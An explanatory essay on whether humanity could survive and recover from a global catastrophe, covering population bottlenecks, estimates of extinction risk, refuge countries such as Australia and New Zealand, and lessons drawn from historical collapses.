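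In 1790 nine mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* settled on Pitcairn Island with six Polynesian men, eleven women and a baby girl. Ten years later only one of the fifteen men was alive, and most of the others had died in fights among themselves. The women and children survived, and by 1856 the island had over 190 inhabitants. Polynesians had also settled the island centuries earlier, but they were gone by the time the mutineers arrived.

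Some animals have come back from similar losses. *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck* (Chan, Anderson and Hadly, 2006) used ancient DNA to study a burrowing rodent in Patagonia whose effective number of females fell from about 95,000 to fewer than 300. The rodent survived for at least 2,000 years with very little genetic variety. Hunters killed all but a few dozen northern elephant seals in the nineteenth century, but more than 200,000 are alive today. *Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* estimates that the seals' effective population was nearly 13,000 before the hunt.

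These successes are a biased sample, since founder groups that died out have no descendants to study. A population can also recover and still die out, as Neanderthals did. According to *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals*, a single lineage replaced most of the older ones after about 65,000 years ago and expanded rapidly. Neanderthal numbers fell sharply again after about 45,000 years ago, and they disappeared about three thousand years later.

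### The disputed bottleneck of 1,280 people

*Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck* (Hu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) infers from the genomes of 3,154 living people that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between about 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. The total population would have been somewhat larger, since it would have included children and old people. If this is right, a population the size of a large village lasted about 117,000 years without any modern knowledge.

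The method, called FitCoal, counts how many gene variants appear in one of the sampled genomes, how many in two, and so on, then looks for the population history that best explains these counts. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, pointed out that very different histories can produce almost the same counts. They constructed a history with only a mild decline, but with counts that closely matched those of the proposed bottleneck. When they tested three methods on it, two recovered roughly the right history, but the third, FitCoal, wrongly inferred a sharp crash.

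They also found it odd that Hu and colleagues had detected the crash in African populations but not in others. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so any earlier crash should have left traces in both groups. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans*, found that a model without the bottleneck fitted the data better than one with it.

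The bottleneck's proponents replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested FitCoal and mushi, the program that Deng and colleagues had used to construct their alternative history, against ten billion simulations. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal's expected counts matched the simulations in 194 of 215 categories, while mushi's were far less accurate. FitCoal also found a bottleneck in simulated data that contained one, and mushi missed it. The researchers now report similar bottlenecks in African and non-African populations.

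The reply resolves the puzzle about Africa and raises doubts about mushi. But Deng and colleagues mainly objected that FitCoal finds a crash where there was none, and tests on data that contain a crash cannot answer that objection. The fossil evidence is also inconclusive. The FitCoal team cites a gap in the African record, while the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash* quotes a researcher who would expect gaps everywhere if the cold had been severe worldwide. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* offers another possibility, that modern humans descend from two long-separated populations, only one of which went through a sharp bottleneck.

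The crash remains unproven, and even if it happened, it would be limited evidence about a modern collapse because those ancestors already knew how to live off the land. Our survival is also little evidence of how dangerous the crash was, since we would not be here to study it if it had killed everyone.

### Rodriguez's three cases

Rodriguez estimates the chance of extinction within about a generation after each of three disasters.

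| Disaster | Dead | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| Nuclear war | 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Ruined infrastructure, severe cooling | Fairly unlikely |

A reply published below Rodriguez's study gives her range for the nuclear war as 1% to 10%. She thinks the extra obstacles in the worst case add another 10% to 20%.

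Rodriguez's main reason for optimism about survival after the pandemic is that one to two billion people already live by subsistence farming. Even if only a tenth of them kept their land and tools, there would be far more than enough people to keep the species going. She takes seriously the cases of European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The more than 100 men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the Inuit did, and in Australia the Burke and Wills expedition did not know how to prepare a desert plant safely. Rodriguez looked for the missing knowledge in a best-selling survival guide and found nearly all of it, or a close substitute. Survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic sheeting, which make most survival skills easier. Her biggest uncertainty is whether people who had only read about a skill such as seal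 hunting could actually do it.

The nuclear war would add cold and radiation. In the models she cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but only 5–10°C further south, so farming could continue in some regions. An older study found that a 10,000-megaton war would spread lethal fallout over about 30% of the northern land area. American and Russian arsenals now hold about 2,500 megatons, so lethal fallout might cover 7.5% of that land if the area shrinks in proportion. A very large number of people could live there, but fallout loses most of its radioactivity within weeks.

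In the worst case, the survivors might live in bands too small to last. If 800,000 people formed 80,000 bands of ten and spread evenly over 130 million square kilometres of land, each band would have about 1,600 square kilometres, a square with sides of 40 kilometres. With bands of 100, the sides would be about 130 kilometres. Rodriguez expects many bands to meet at rivers, roads and abandoned cities, or to signal with fires and home-made radios. She also assumes they could use cars in the early years, though according to a reply, petrol goes bad within months. People can walk 40 kilometres in two days, so bands could meet without cars if they were on the same landmass.

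Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of people have died, leaving between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. This estimate is her judgement of how many setbacks so few people could survive, and does not come from a model.

### Eight hundred groups

To show how pessimistic one would have to be to expect extinction, Rodriguez divides the survivors into groups and supposes that each has the same chance p of dying out, whatever happens to the others. With n groups, the chance that all of them die out is pⁿ. If 800,000 people live in 800 groups of a thousand, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the result is

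0.99⁸⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,000

On average eight groups would survive. Other assumptions give very different answers:

| Number of groups | Each has a 99% chance of dying out | Each has a 90% chance | Each has an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 in 3,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 80 | 45% | 1 in 4,600 | 1 in 57 million |
| 8 | 92% | 43% | 17% |

Rodriguez thinks the highest chance of dying out that anyone should assume is 90% for a group of 10,000 and 80% for a group of 100,000. If there were 800,000 survivors, they would form 80 groups of the smaller size or 8 of the larger. Being split into many small groups improves the species' chances only if small groups are not much more likely to die out than large ones, and the table doesn't show whether that is true.

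The calculation is also sensitive to p when p is high. If each of the 800 groups had a 99.9% chance of dying out rather than 99%, the chance of extinction would be 45% instead of 1 in 3,000. Nobody could tell in advance whether a band of survivors had a 1% or a 0.1% chance of surviving. The table is therefore convincing only to someone who thinks a typical group's chances are clearly better than that.

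One reply points out that Rodriguez expects fighting over food to reduce the pandemic's 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million, but her calculation still divides 4 billion people into groups. Starting from 10 million would make little difference if they lived in groups of a thousand, since there would still be 10,000 groups.

### A threat to every group at once

Now add a common cause with a 5% chance of killing every group. The total risk becomes

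0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0003 ≈ 0.0503, or about 5%

The total is now more than 150 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the common cause. Doubling the number of groups to 1,600 would leave the total at 5%. The 5% is invented for illustration, but just five independent threats with a 1% chance each would produce about the same figure.

Shared conditions can have this effect even when no single event kills everyone. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the world after the collapse is fairly mild and each group has a 50% chance of dying out, and a 10% chance that it is so harsh that each group's risk is 99.99%. The average group then has a 55% chance of dying out, far below 99%. Yet the chance that all 800 groups die out is about 9%, because in the harsh world almost every group fails for the same reasons.

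Rodriguez acknowledges that nuclear winter would affect every group to some degree, and that survivors everywhere might suffer from similar shock and distrust. She still considers independence a fairly robust assumption in the worst case. But distance does not protect scattered groups against everything:

| Possible common cause | What it would need to kill every group | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
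| Lasting disease | Reach every valley and island and keep deaths above births for generations | It tends to die out in small, isolated groups |
| Sunlight loss | Stop farming, fishing and foraging everywhere until stored food is gone | Some regions cool much less than others |
| Fallout | Lethal doses on every continent | It is uneven and weakens quickly |
| Second war | Working weapons, and survivors crowded into one region | Scattered bands are hard to find and attack |
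| Weapons that hunt survivors | Vast numbers that keep working without supplies | No country has such an arsenal |
| Giant asteroid | An impact severe enough to have the same effects everywhere | Such impacts are extremely rare |

A critic who otherwise thinks Rodriguez is too pessimistic raised the threat from hunting weapons in a reply. The critic expects most of the extinction risk from war to come from a single future conflict that uses millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of engineered disease and billions of armed drones. A calculation based on today's arsenals would miss that risk.

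Threats can also combine. For example, severe cooling might drive all the survivors into one part of Australia, where a drought or a single nuclear attack could affect them all. Rodriguez considers this one of the more plausible routes to extinction, though she thinks the survivors would be very unlikely to end up in one place.

### Fighting over what is left

Sociologists who study hurricanes, earthquakes and tsunamis find that people mostly cooperate afterwards and rarely loot. In Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez describes how quickly Hiroshima recovered after the atomic bomb, with trains running on about the second day and a bank open again within days, though its staff had died. But people in Hiroshima could expect help from the rest of Japan, and after a global collapse no outside help would come. Rodriguez raises the same objection to the disaster research in a written study,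 and predicts that armed groups would seize the remaining food and kill their rivals or leave them to starve.

Hanson explains why cooperation might break down. People usually keep their promises because they expect to need one another later, but the future matters less to someone who may not live through the month. A judge in danger of starving might take a bribe. Others would then expect thieves to go free, so they would stop planting crops that someone could steal.

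Rodriguez expects most of the violence to stop once there is enough food for those still alive, because fighting would then be more dangerous than sharing. By the time of the interview she was more optimistic, and argued that people cannot live by theft for long because they need someone to steal from. In several replies to her study, critics object that hunger is only one motive for violence. People who had lost their families in a war might want revenge, and leaders might want power. Two groups that both prefer peace might still fight if each feared that the other was about to attack, which political scientists call the *security dilemma*.

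These objections are good reasons to expect more deaths, but weaker reasons to expect extinction. The two world wars killed about 20 million and 75 million people, far fewer than the 800 million who survive the nuclear war in Rodriguez's study. As their numbers fell, survivors would have more trouble finding one another to fight. Hoarding could even help the species survive a famine so severe that equal shares would be too small to keep anyone alive. The greater danger is that armies would burn seed stores and slaughter breeding animals, which would lower the carrying capacity.

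Fear of infection could also keep groups apart, which Rodriguez lists among her main uncertainties. An isolated band of ten with only three girls, who go on to have an average of 1.32 daughters each, would have about a 17% chance of losing all its female lines by bad luck. She finds it extremely unlikely that thousands of groups would all stay apart for a generation, since larger groups can divide the work and a disease may die out when it cannot spread.

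The numbers support her argument. The 80,000 bands could form 8,000 clusters of ten neighbouring bands. If only one cluster in a hundred merged, there would be 80 groups of 100 people, and the bands in the other clusters might dwindle away. If they did, and each of the 80 groups had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction would again be 45%. Avoidance alone probably would not end the species, but it could leave far fewer viable groups than the optimistic calculation assumes.

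### Wars and decline after the first generation

Several critics broadly accept Rodriguez's conclusion but think the later catastrophes and slow decline she sets aside are more dangerous. One critic asks whether a war among the survivors counts as a second catastrophe, since Rodriguez discusses weapons of mass destruction after the nuclear war but not in the other two cases. This critic would be much less confident in her estimates if they are meant to include such wars.

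Rodriguez doubts that people who can barely feed themselves could use such weapons. The critic replies that survivors would not stay helpless. Some groups might get missiles or laboratories working again before anyone had rebuilt the treaties, alliances and chains of command that now restrain their use. A partial collapse could be more dangerous than a complete one, because some countries would still have working weapons. Another reply is that survivors who live by scavenging may find guns much sooner than they can make ploughs, and that local warlords could hold back farming for decades.

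The replies include no numerical estimates of these risks. They show that "very unlikely within a generation" is a narrower claim than it first appears, and that the fourth link in the chain remains possible as long as the population is small. How often later catastrophes might strike is a separate question from whether the first survivors could live through their first decades.

### How likely is a disaster that leaves too few?

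Hanson approaches the problem from the size of disasters. For many kinds, the chance of an event with severity S above some level s follows a *power law*:

P(S > s) = k × s^(−α)

Here k sets how common the disasters are, and α sets how quickly their frequency falls with size. Hanson gives an α of 0.41 for deaths in wars and in earthquakes. At that value, events at least ten times as deadly are 39% as frequent, so most of the expected deaths come from the very largest events. For terrorist attacks α is 1.4, so events at least ten times as deadly are only 4% as frequent, and most deaths come from smaller attacks.

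The law cannot continue unchanged, since no disaster can kill more people than there are. Hanson compares two ways of ending it. Let T be the total population and D the number of deaths, including those from the collapse that follows. With a hard cutoff,

D = min(S, T)

and any event with a severity of at least T kills everyone. This would suit a threat to which everybody is about equally vulnerable. With Hanson's figures for war, such an event has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year.

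With a soft cutoff,

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

and some people are much harder to kill than others, because they live far away, have stored food or are unusually healthy. An event with S equal to T then kills half the population, and one ten times as severe kills 91%. To leave only 100 people out of eight billion, S would have to be about 80 million times T. Hanson puts the chance of ending up with fewer than 100 survivors at about 1 in 500,000 per year, and assumes that humanity would then die out. If the survivors were too scattered to meet, he notes, it might take many thousands of them to save the species.

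In this model, the chance of fewer than L survivors is proportional to L^0.41. Raising the minimum number of survivors needed from 100 to 1,000 raises the yearly risk from 1 in 500,000 to about 1 in 195,000, and raising it to 10,000 makes the risk about 1 in 76,000. Switching to the hard cutoff makes the risk 500 times as high. The dispute over whether humanity needs a hundred people or several thousand therefore matters much less than whether some survivors would be far better protected than others.

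Hanson calls the analysis crude, and there is no record of any war that killed most of humanity. Estimates of α from past wars also differ considerably. If it were 0.8 instead of 0.41, events a thousand times as deadly would be 0.4% as frequent instead of 6%. A yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 would also give humanity only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. The hard cutoff can't have applied to past wars, when no army could reach every continent, but that is less reassuring for wars with nuclear or biological weapons.

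## Which places could hold out

In Hanson's model, the risk of extinction depends heavily on whether some people are much better protected than others. Geography provides some of that protection. An island can close its ports to keep out a disease, and farms in Queensland would cool less in a nuclear winter than farms in Ukraine. Several researchers have tried to identify the countries most likely to keep their people alive, and perhaps their industry running, if the rest of the world collapsed.

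### Three kinds of catastrophe and no safe country

Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed research on how well different places could withstand sunlight loss, infrastructure loss and biological threats such as pandemics. A database search found 3,200 documents, of which the team kept 75. Specialists in subjects such as volcanoes and cyberattacks added 77 that the search had missed. The researchers recorded every factor that at least one document linked to resilience. They then counted how often the documents named each country as resilient, and added countries they judged to have the right features.

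| Threat | What helps | Places that do well |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight loss | Surplus food, a long growing season, distance from nuclear targets | Australia, then Argentina, Brazil and New Zealand |
| Infrastructure loss | Farms that need few industrial inputs, hydropower, a grid that people can run by hand | Australia and New Zealand if they can still trade, Switzerland, Uruguay |
| Biological threats | Borders that are easy to close, good healthcare, public trust | Australia, New Zealand, Scandinavia, Canada, Switzerland |

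Four advantages recur across the three groups: isolation, enough home-grown food, good government, and decentralisation, so that no single failure can stop everything. Australia has most of them. It grows far more food than its people eat, in several climate zones, and has plenty of coal and gas. No country in the Southern Hemisphere has nuclear weapons, and the surrounding ocean would moderate the cold of a nuclear winter, which could freeze the ground deeply enough to damage most water systems north of 25° latitude. Being in the Southern Hemisphere is less of an advantage against volcanic eruptions. According to *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, about 60% of the 1,850 eruptions in one set of ice-core records were in the Northern Hemisphere.

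Australia is the only country the documents name as resilient to all three kinds of threat, but Jehn and colleagues do not consider it safe from any of them. Its alliance with the United States could make it a target, and it imports medicines, fuel and fertiliser. They suggest that Tasmania might serve as a refuge within Australia, but it lies in one of the zones where solar storms are most likely to damage power grids. The Strategist's *Burying its head in the sand, Australia is worryingly complacent* cites a Red Cross survey in which only 10% of Australians were actively prepared for any disaster.

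The count measures how often researchers have recommended a country, not how likely it is to survive. A small group that includes Matt Boyd, an author of the review, wrote many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Uruguay has many of the same advantages, but hardly anyone has studied it.

### The price of isolation

During the COVID-19 pandemic, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. Places that tried to keep the virus out or eliminate it had slightly fewer deaths than in normal years. These figures are good evidence that closed borders can slow a disease, but weak evidence that islands can manage alone, because cargo ships kept bringing them fuel and medicines, and most reopened only after receiving vaccines, usually from abroad. After an infrastructure loss, the distance that helped protect islands from the virus would leave them waiting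 for transformers and engineers that might never arrive.

Industry involves a similar trade-off. A country with many factories could convert some of them to make food in a nuclear winter, but it probably also depends on computers and distant suppliers that it would lose if infrastructure failed. Ukraine was able to switch its grid to manual control after a cyberattack partly because its equipment was old.

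A ranking therefore depends on which disaster seems most likely. Suppose one country scores 9 out of 10 for sunlight loss and 3 for infrastructure loss, while another scores 5 and 7. If sunlight loss counts double, the first country wins by 21 points to 17. If infrastructure loss counts double, the second wins by 19 to 15. Denkenberger told Live Science's *Where on Earth is safest from global catastrophe?* that estimating these weights would be a useful next step, and until someone does, the order of the countries below Australia means little.

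### Two earlier rankings

In *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter* (2022), New Zealand researchers Boyd and Wilson asked which island nations could feed themselves and keep an industrial society going after a loss of sunlight. They applied an early version of the Rutgers team's crop results to 38 island nations and set the minimum food supply at 2,200 kilocalories per person per day. With 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands would still produce enough. With 5 million tonnes, Indonesia, Mauritius and the Philippines would too.

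Boyd and Wilson then compared these eight nations on 13 criteria, including energy, manufacturing, political stability, education and military spending. The figures below come from their preprint, and the published paper revised some of them slightly.

| Country | Food produced now (kilocalories per person per day) | Food produced with 150 million tonnes of soot | Average rank among the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
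| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 2.8 |
| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 4.4 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | 4.7 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 5.8 |

Australia could feed another 85 million people even in this case, and New Zealand another 4 million. Together that is about 1% of humanity.

The average gives every criterion the same weight, so the share of people who use the internet counts as much as food. Indonesia ranks fourth although it could not feed its whole population after the largest war. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands could feed theirs, but they rank below Mauritius because they have little industry. For the survival of the species, an island of well-fed farmers may be worth as much as an industrial one. The ranking is more relevant to whether anyone would keep the technology needed for recovery.

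Earlier, Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, also ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. They noted that a large island within a country, such as Tasmania, Hokkaido or New Zealand's South Island, might make a better refuge than the whole country. They did not measure how quickly each government could close its borders, which could matter most in a fast-spreading pandemic.

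King and Jones (2021), in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*, reached a somewhat different shortlist: New Zealand, Iceland, the United Kingdom, Australia and Ireland. They took the 20 countries that scored best on an index of vulnerability to climate change and readiness to adapt, then scored each from 1 to 5 on farmland per person, on isolation, and on energy and manufacturing. By their figures, Australia has about 16 hectares of farmland per person, New Zealand 2.3, Ireland 0.9 and the United Kingdom 0.3.

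Britain does well because King and Jones considered a general breakdown of the world's complex systems, with climate change as a main cause. It would do far worse in a nuclear winter because it is a nuclear power at a high latitude. The initial 20 countries included none from South America or Africa, so Argentina and Uruguay could not make the shortlist.

### How New Zealand could eat well and still lose its industry

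In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord saw little reason to doubt that New Zealand would come through a nuclear winter with most of its technology and institutions. Boyd and Wilson disagree, though they accept that food is not the main problem. Even with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere, the milk powder New Zealand normally exports could meet about 90% of its people's dietary energy needs. But the country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all of its refined fuel.

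If fuel tankers stopped reaching New Zealand, the country would depend on its stored diesel. Rules introduced in 2025 require fuel companies to hold at least 21 days' supply, which would last about seven months if the government immediately cut use to a tenth of normal. After that, lorries could no longer collect milk from farms, and farmers would have to pour most of it away while people in Auckland went short. The ferries between the two main islands would stop. Hydroelectric dams would keep generating power, but repair crews would struggle to reach fallen lines, and districts without power would lose their water pumps and milking machines.

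Electric lorries would help, but only about 1% of New Zealand's vehicles were electric in 2022, and electric lorries also need imported tyres and electronics. The country makes few complicated machine parts and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential equipment. Boyd and Wilson fear that one failure would lead to another until New Zealanders were farming roughly as people did in the eighteenth century.

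This outcome is possible, but the fuel shortage need not cause a famine. By a rough estimate, feeding 5.3 million people on wheat alone would take about 1.25 million tonnes a year. If the cold cut yields to 4 tonnes per hectare, farmers would need a little over 300,000 hectares, and at 100 litres of diesel per hectare they would burn about 31 million litres. New Zealand normally uses more than 3 billion litres a year, so the compulsory stock alone would hold enough for several harvests. Stored diesel usually goes bad after a year or so, and the wheat would still have to reach the cities. Even so, a government that reserved fuel for farms from the first day would have time to expand biodiesel production. It would have much more trouble replacing the thousands of imported parts that keep factories, hospitals and telephone networks running.

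### Bunkers, submarines and isolated peoples

A refuge can also be a place that someone has built or stocked for the purpose. *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (Beckstead, 2015) looked at the refuges that already exist. Most of the numbers below are his and are more than ten years old.

| Refuge | What it protects against best | How many people | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
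| Swiss public shelters | Blast and fallout | The whole population, with a million places to spare | 4.5 months of food |
| Private shelters from one American company | Fallout, and disease if nobody infected gets in | About 10,000 | 6 months to 5 years |
| Nuclear submarines | Fallout and disease | Just over 100 in each, with 59 in the US fleet | About 90 days |
| Stocked remote islands | Disease and attacks on cities | As many as the stores or land can feed | Until the stores run out, or longer with farming |
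| Isolated peoples | Disease and infrastructure loss | More than 100 groups | As long as their land can feed them |

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) argues that submarines could be very cheap refuges. A nuclear submarine's reactor can provide power, oxygen and fresh water for years, so the crew would mainly need more food. The crew would also have to include more women, because the descendants of a mostly male crew would soon become inbred.

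Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, favour refuges that need nothing from the Earth's surface. People underground could make food by chemical synthesis and use groundwater or ice to keep waste heat from building up. A refuge in space would be even more isolated, but very expensive. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) argues that supporters of a space refuge should have to name a specific threat against which it would help more than protected food, energy and supplies on Earth.

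Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would add much. To save humanity, a refuge must survive a catastrophe and then do something for the recovery that nobody outside could do. An earthquake would leave too many other survivors for the refuge to matter, and a hostile superintelligent AI could probably destroy the refuge too. He found only two disasters in which only the people inside might survive, an engineered pandemic and a war with cobalt bombs, which would spread unusually long-lasting fallout. For that to happen, the pandemic would have to reach all the isolated peoples. As far as is publicly known, nobody has built a cobalt bomb.

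In a famine, a refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food. A secret one might still help, because its occupants could keep enough for themselves while everyone else shared or fought over too little. After a collapse, a refuge could also bring together people who already trusted one another and had food, tools and practical skills. Beckstead thinks these uses deserve more study, but expects more benefit from preventing pandemics and nuclear war and from learning to expand food production quickly.

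His argument is convincing for any single disaster that leaves many scattered survivors. He deliberately left out combinations of disasters, such as a pandemic followed by an asteroid impact, in which a refuge could be most useful. A few well-stocked refuges would also do more good than many ordinary groups if the refuges were safe from something that threatened all the groups at once.

### What a surviving region would need

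Fuel is the most urgent need. Australia produces more than three times as much energy as it uses, but most of that is coal and gas, and it imports most of its petrol and diesel. Stocks would eventually run out, so a lasting solution requires a new source of fuel. Boyd and Wilson suggest that New Zealand bring back refining or expand biofuels, and make sure farm machines can run on biodiesel, hydrogen or electricity.

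Fertiliser shortages would be less urgent in some places. New Zealand makes some of its own nitrogen fertiliser from natural gas, and Jehn and colleagues report that the phosphorus already in its soils could last for years or decades. Medicines are harder to supply locally, because a factory that makes one drug often cannot make another and may import its ingredients. A region could start by stockpiling a few essential drugs, such as insulin, antibiotics and anaesthetics, and maintaining the means to make more.

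Losing a small share of equipment can stop a much larger share of production. In the Second World War, Japan lost about 30% of its industrial capacity, and its output fell by around 80%. Boyd and Wilson therefore recommend identifying and stockpiling the parts that no local workshop could replace, especially for power, water and communications.

Even Australia could not store or make everything it needed, so a surviving region would need trading partners. Jehn told the German science news service idw (*Wohin, wenn die Welt untergeht?*, 2026) that countries could sign treaties now to keep essential goods moving in an emergency. He thinks they would have little chance of reaching a good compromise afterwards. A treaty might not hold if a government's own people were hungry, as the export bans of 2007–2008 suggest. It would be more likely to last between neighbours if each supplied something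 essential to the other. Australia might send steel and coal to New Zealand, for example, but New Zealand would have to offer something other than food, because Australia grows plenty of its own.

Governments have done little of this planning. *From Disaster Response to Anticipatory Governance* criticises a 2025 draft briefing on long-term resilience from the New Zealand prime minister's department for covering familiar local hazards but leaving out global catastrophes. Boyd recommends preparing at least two islands, in different hemispheres, in case a war or an eruption disables one.

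## What past collapses show about recovery

States and regions have collapsed many times, and their histories give some idea of how many people die, what the survivors keep and how long their descendants take to rebuild. They are also the main evidence on whether a collapse could be permanent, although no country has ever had to hold out while the rest of the world collapsed.

### What archaeologists measure

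Archaeologists estimate population from houses, graves and the number of radiocarbon-dated objects in a region. They judge the reach of a government from its buildings and records, trade from imported pottery and shipwrecks, and literacy from inscriptions.

The archaeologist Joseph Tainter, whose theory of collapse is the best known, defines it in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) as the loss of much of an established level of social and political complexity within a few decades. The society is left with fewer ranks and specialised jobs, weaker central control, less trade, fewer monuments and a smaller territory. Tainter's definition does not require mass death, although he notes that population usually falls sharply as well. *Goliath's Curse* (Kemp, 2025), a history of collapse since the origin of our species, uses a stricter definition, in which government, the economy and population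 must all break down together, fairly quickly and for a long time.

Over the long run, a state's population, territory and the size of its largest settlement tend to rise and fall together. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) analyzed these figures for past states in Seshat, a databank of world history, and found that a single measure of size accounts for 90.6% of the variation in all three.

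When a state collapses, its towns and economy may or may not collapse with it. Kemp imagines a woman born in Roman Britain in 360, who might have grown up in a busy market town where people used coins and spoke Latin. By the time she was sixty, the country would have had no large towns, coinage or Roman officials. For an aristocrat in southern France over the same years, little would have changed except who collected the taxes.

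Population is the hardest of these to measure, because archaeologists who find an empty village often cannot tell whether the inhabitants died or left. Kemp reports in *The rewards of ruin* that about 656,500 people may have been killed in Syria's civil war, while about 14 million, roughly 20 times as many, fled their homes. If the same ratio held in an ancient region that lost 60% of its people, only about 3% of the original population would have died. Ancient collapses may therefore have been less deadly than their population losses suggest, but in a global collapse refugees might have nowhere better to go.

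### Tainter and the rising cost of complexity

Tainter argues that societies solve problems by becoming more complex. They appoint officials, dig canals and raise armies, which takes labour and energy. People first choose the solutions that achieve the most for the least labour and energy, so later solutions take more and achieve less. The *marginal return* is the extra benefit divided by the extra labour and energy.

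Suppose a kingdom gets 50 units of benefit from putting 10 units of labour into its government. With 20 units of labour it gets 80, with 30 it gets 90, and with 40 it gets only 80. The marginal return falls from 5 to 3, then to 1, then to −1. At 40 units, people could get the same benefit for half the labour by going back to a simpler society.

A society on the falling part of this curve is vulnerable because it has already committed its reserves, leaving little for an invasion or a drought, and because its provinces gain less and less by staying. Rome is Tainter's main example. Conquest paid well at first, because each new province brought in treasure that earlier rulers had built up over generations. Once the treasure was spent, the Romans still had to pay for garrisons and officials for centuries. The republic survived enormous defeats by Hannibal in the third century BCE, but the empire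 never recovered from the battle of Hadrianople in 378 CE, even though its losses there were smaller relative to its wealth.

Tainter found the same pattern in modern economies. Between 1951 and 1966, raising world food production by 34% took 63% more spending on tractors, 146% more on nitrate fertilisers and 300% more on pesticides. He did not conclude that collapse was close, since rich countries can afford falling returns for a long time and new sources of energy can postpone the problem.

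On this view, collapse can be a sensible way to save money. This would also explain why some recoveries were slow, because people who could rebuild a state might not want to until it was worth the taxes again.

The anthropologist Edmund Leach wrote a scathing critique of Tainter in the London Review of Books, *Sudden losses of complexity*. He objected that Tainter had defined the two terms so that collapse is simply the loss of complexity, and had picked cases that fit. One was the Kachin of Burma, whom Leach had studied and who he said had not collapsed in the way Tainter described.

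Another difficulty is that nobody has the financial records of a Maya kingdom, so Tainter usually infers the falling returns from the collapse they are meant to explain. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) calls the theory a useful general framework but finds little agreement among scholars on what causes collapses. Tainter's idea seems a plausible explanation of why some states become fragile, but it has never been fairly tested against states that did not fall.

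### Five disasters and what came back

Most of the figures below are rough, and specialists dispute nearly all of them. The population losses for the Late Bronze Age and the city of Rome come from Kemp.

| Disaster | When | Estimated loss | What lasted | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age collapse, eastern Mediterranean | About 1200–1100 BCE | 40–60% in Greece, up to 75% in Babylonia | Egypt, Phoenician ports, village farming | About 400 years until Greeks wrote again |
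| Fall of the western Roman Empire | Mainly the fifth century CE | 97% in the city of Rome, far less in the countryside | The eastern empire, the Church, Latin | About 1,500 years for the city |
| Classic Maya collapse, southern lowlands | About 750–950 | Up to 90% | Northern cities, books, Mayan languages | Large cities never returned |
| Black Death, Europe | 1347–1351 | 30–50% | Governments, towns, trade | Nearly 300 years in England |
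| Depopulation of the Americas | 1492 to about 1600 | About 90% | Hundreds of peoples and languages | About 250 years more, largely through immigration and slavery |

Of the five collapses, the Late Bronze Age comes closest to a collapse of connected systems. Egypt, the Hittites in what is now Turkey, the Mycenaean palaces of Greece and their neighbours traded and signed treaties with one another, and within a century most of these states had broken up or shrunk. Mycenaean scribes had used writing mainly for palace accounts. When the palaces burned, nobody needed the accounts, and the script disappeared. Greeks regained writing in the eighth century BCE by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose ports had survived. They could not have done so if every port had failed.

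*Demystifying Collapse* (Haldon, 2020) argues that Rome fell gradually, in ways that differed from region to region, and that popular accounts wrongly treat the fall as a single event. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones estimated in 1978 that Europe's population fell from 36 million in the year 200 to 26 million in 600, and returned to 36 million by about 1000. The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, partly because the free grain stopped coming and residents moved away, and it did not reach a million again until the 1930s. Lead in Greenland's ice, which reflects how much silver people were mining and smelting, dropped during a plague in the 160s and stayed low for more than 500 years. Britain fared worst, as people there stopped using coins and making pots on a wheel for two centuries or more.

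Middleton (2017), in *Introducing Collapse*, points out that researchers described the Maya collapse as a complex process that took two centuries, although news reports, including one on their work, often blame a drought. Kings in the southern lowlands put up their last known dated monument in 909, and people left the great cities. Literacy survived further north, where Chichén Itzá grew and Maya scribes kept writing books until the Spanish burned most of them. Tainter warns that some of the lost southern population may have emigrated, but the south stayed thinly settled for about a thousand years.

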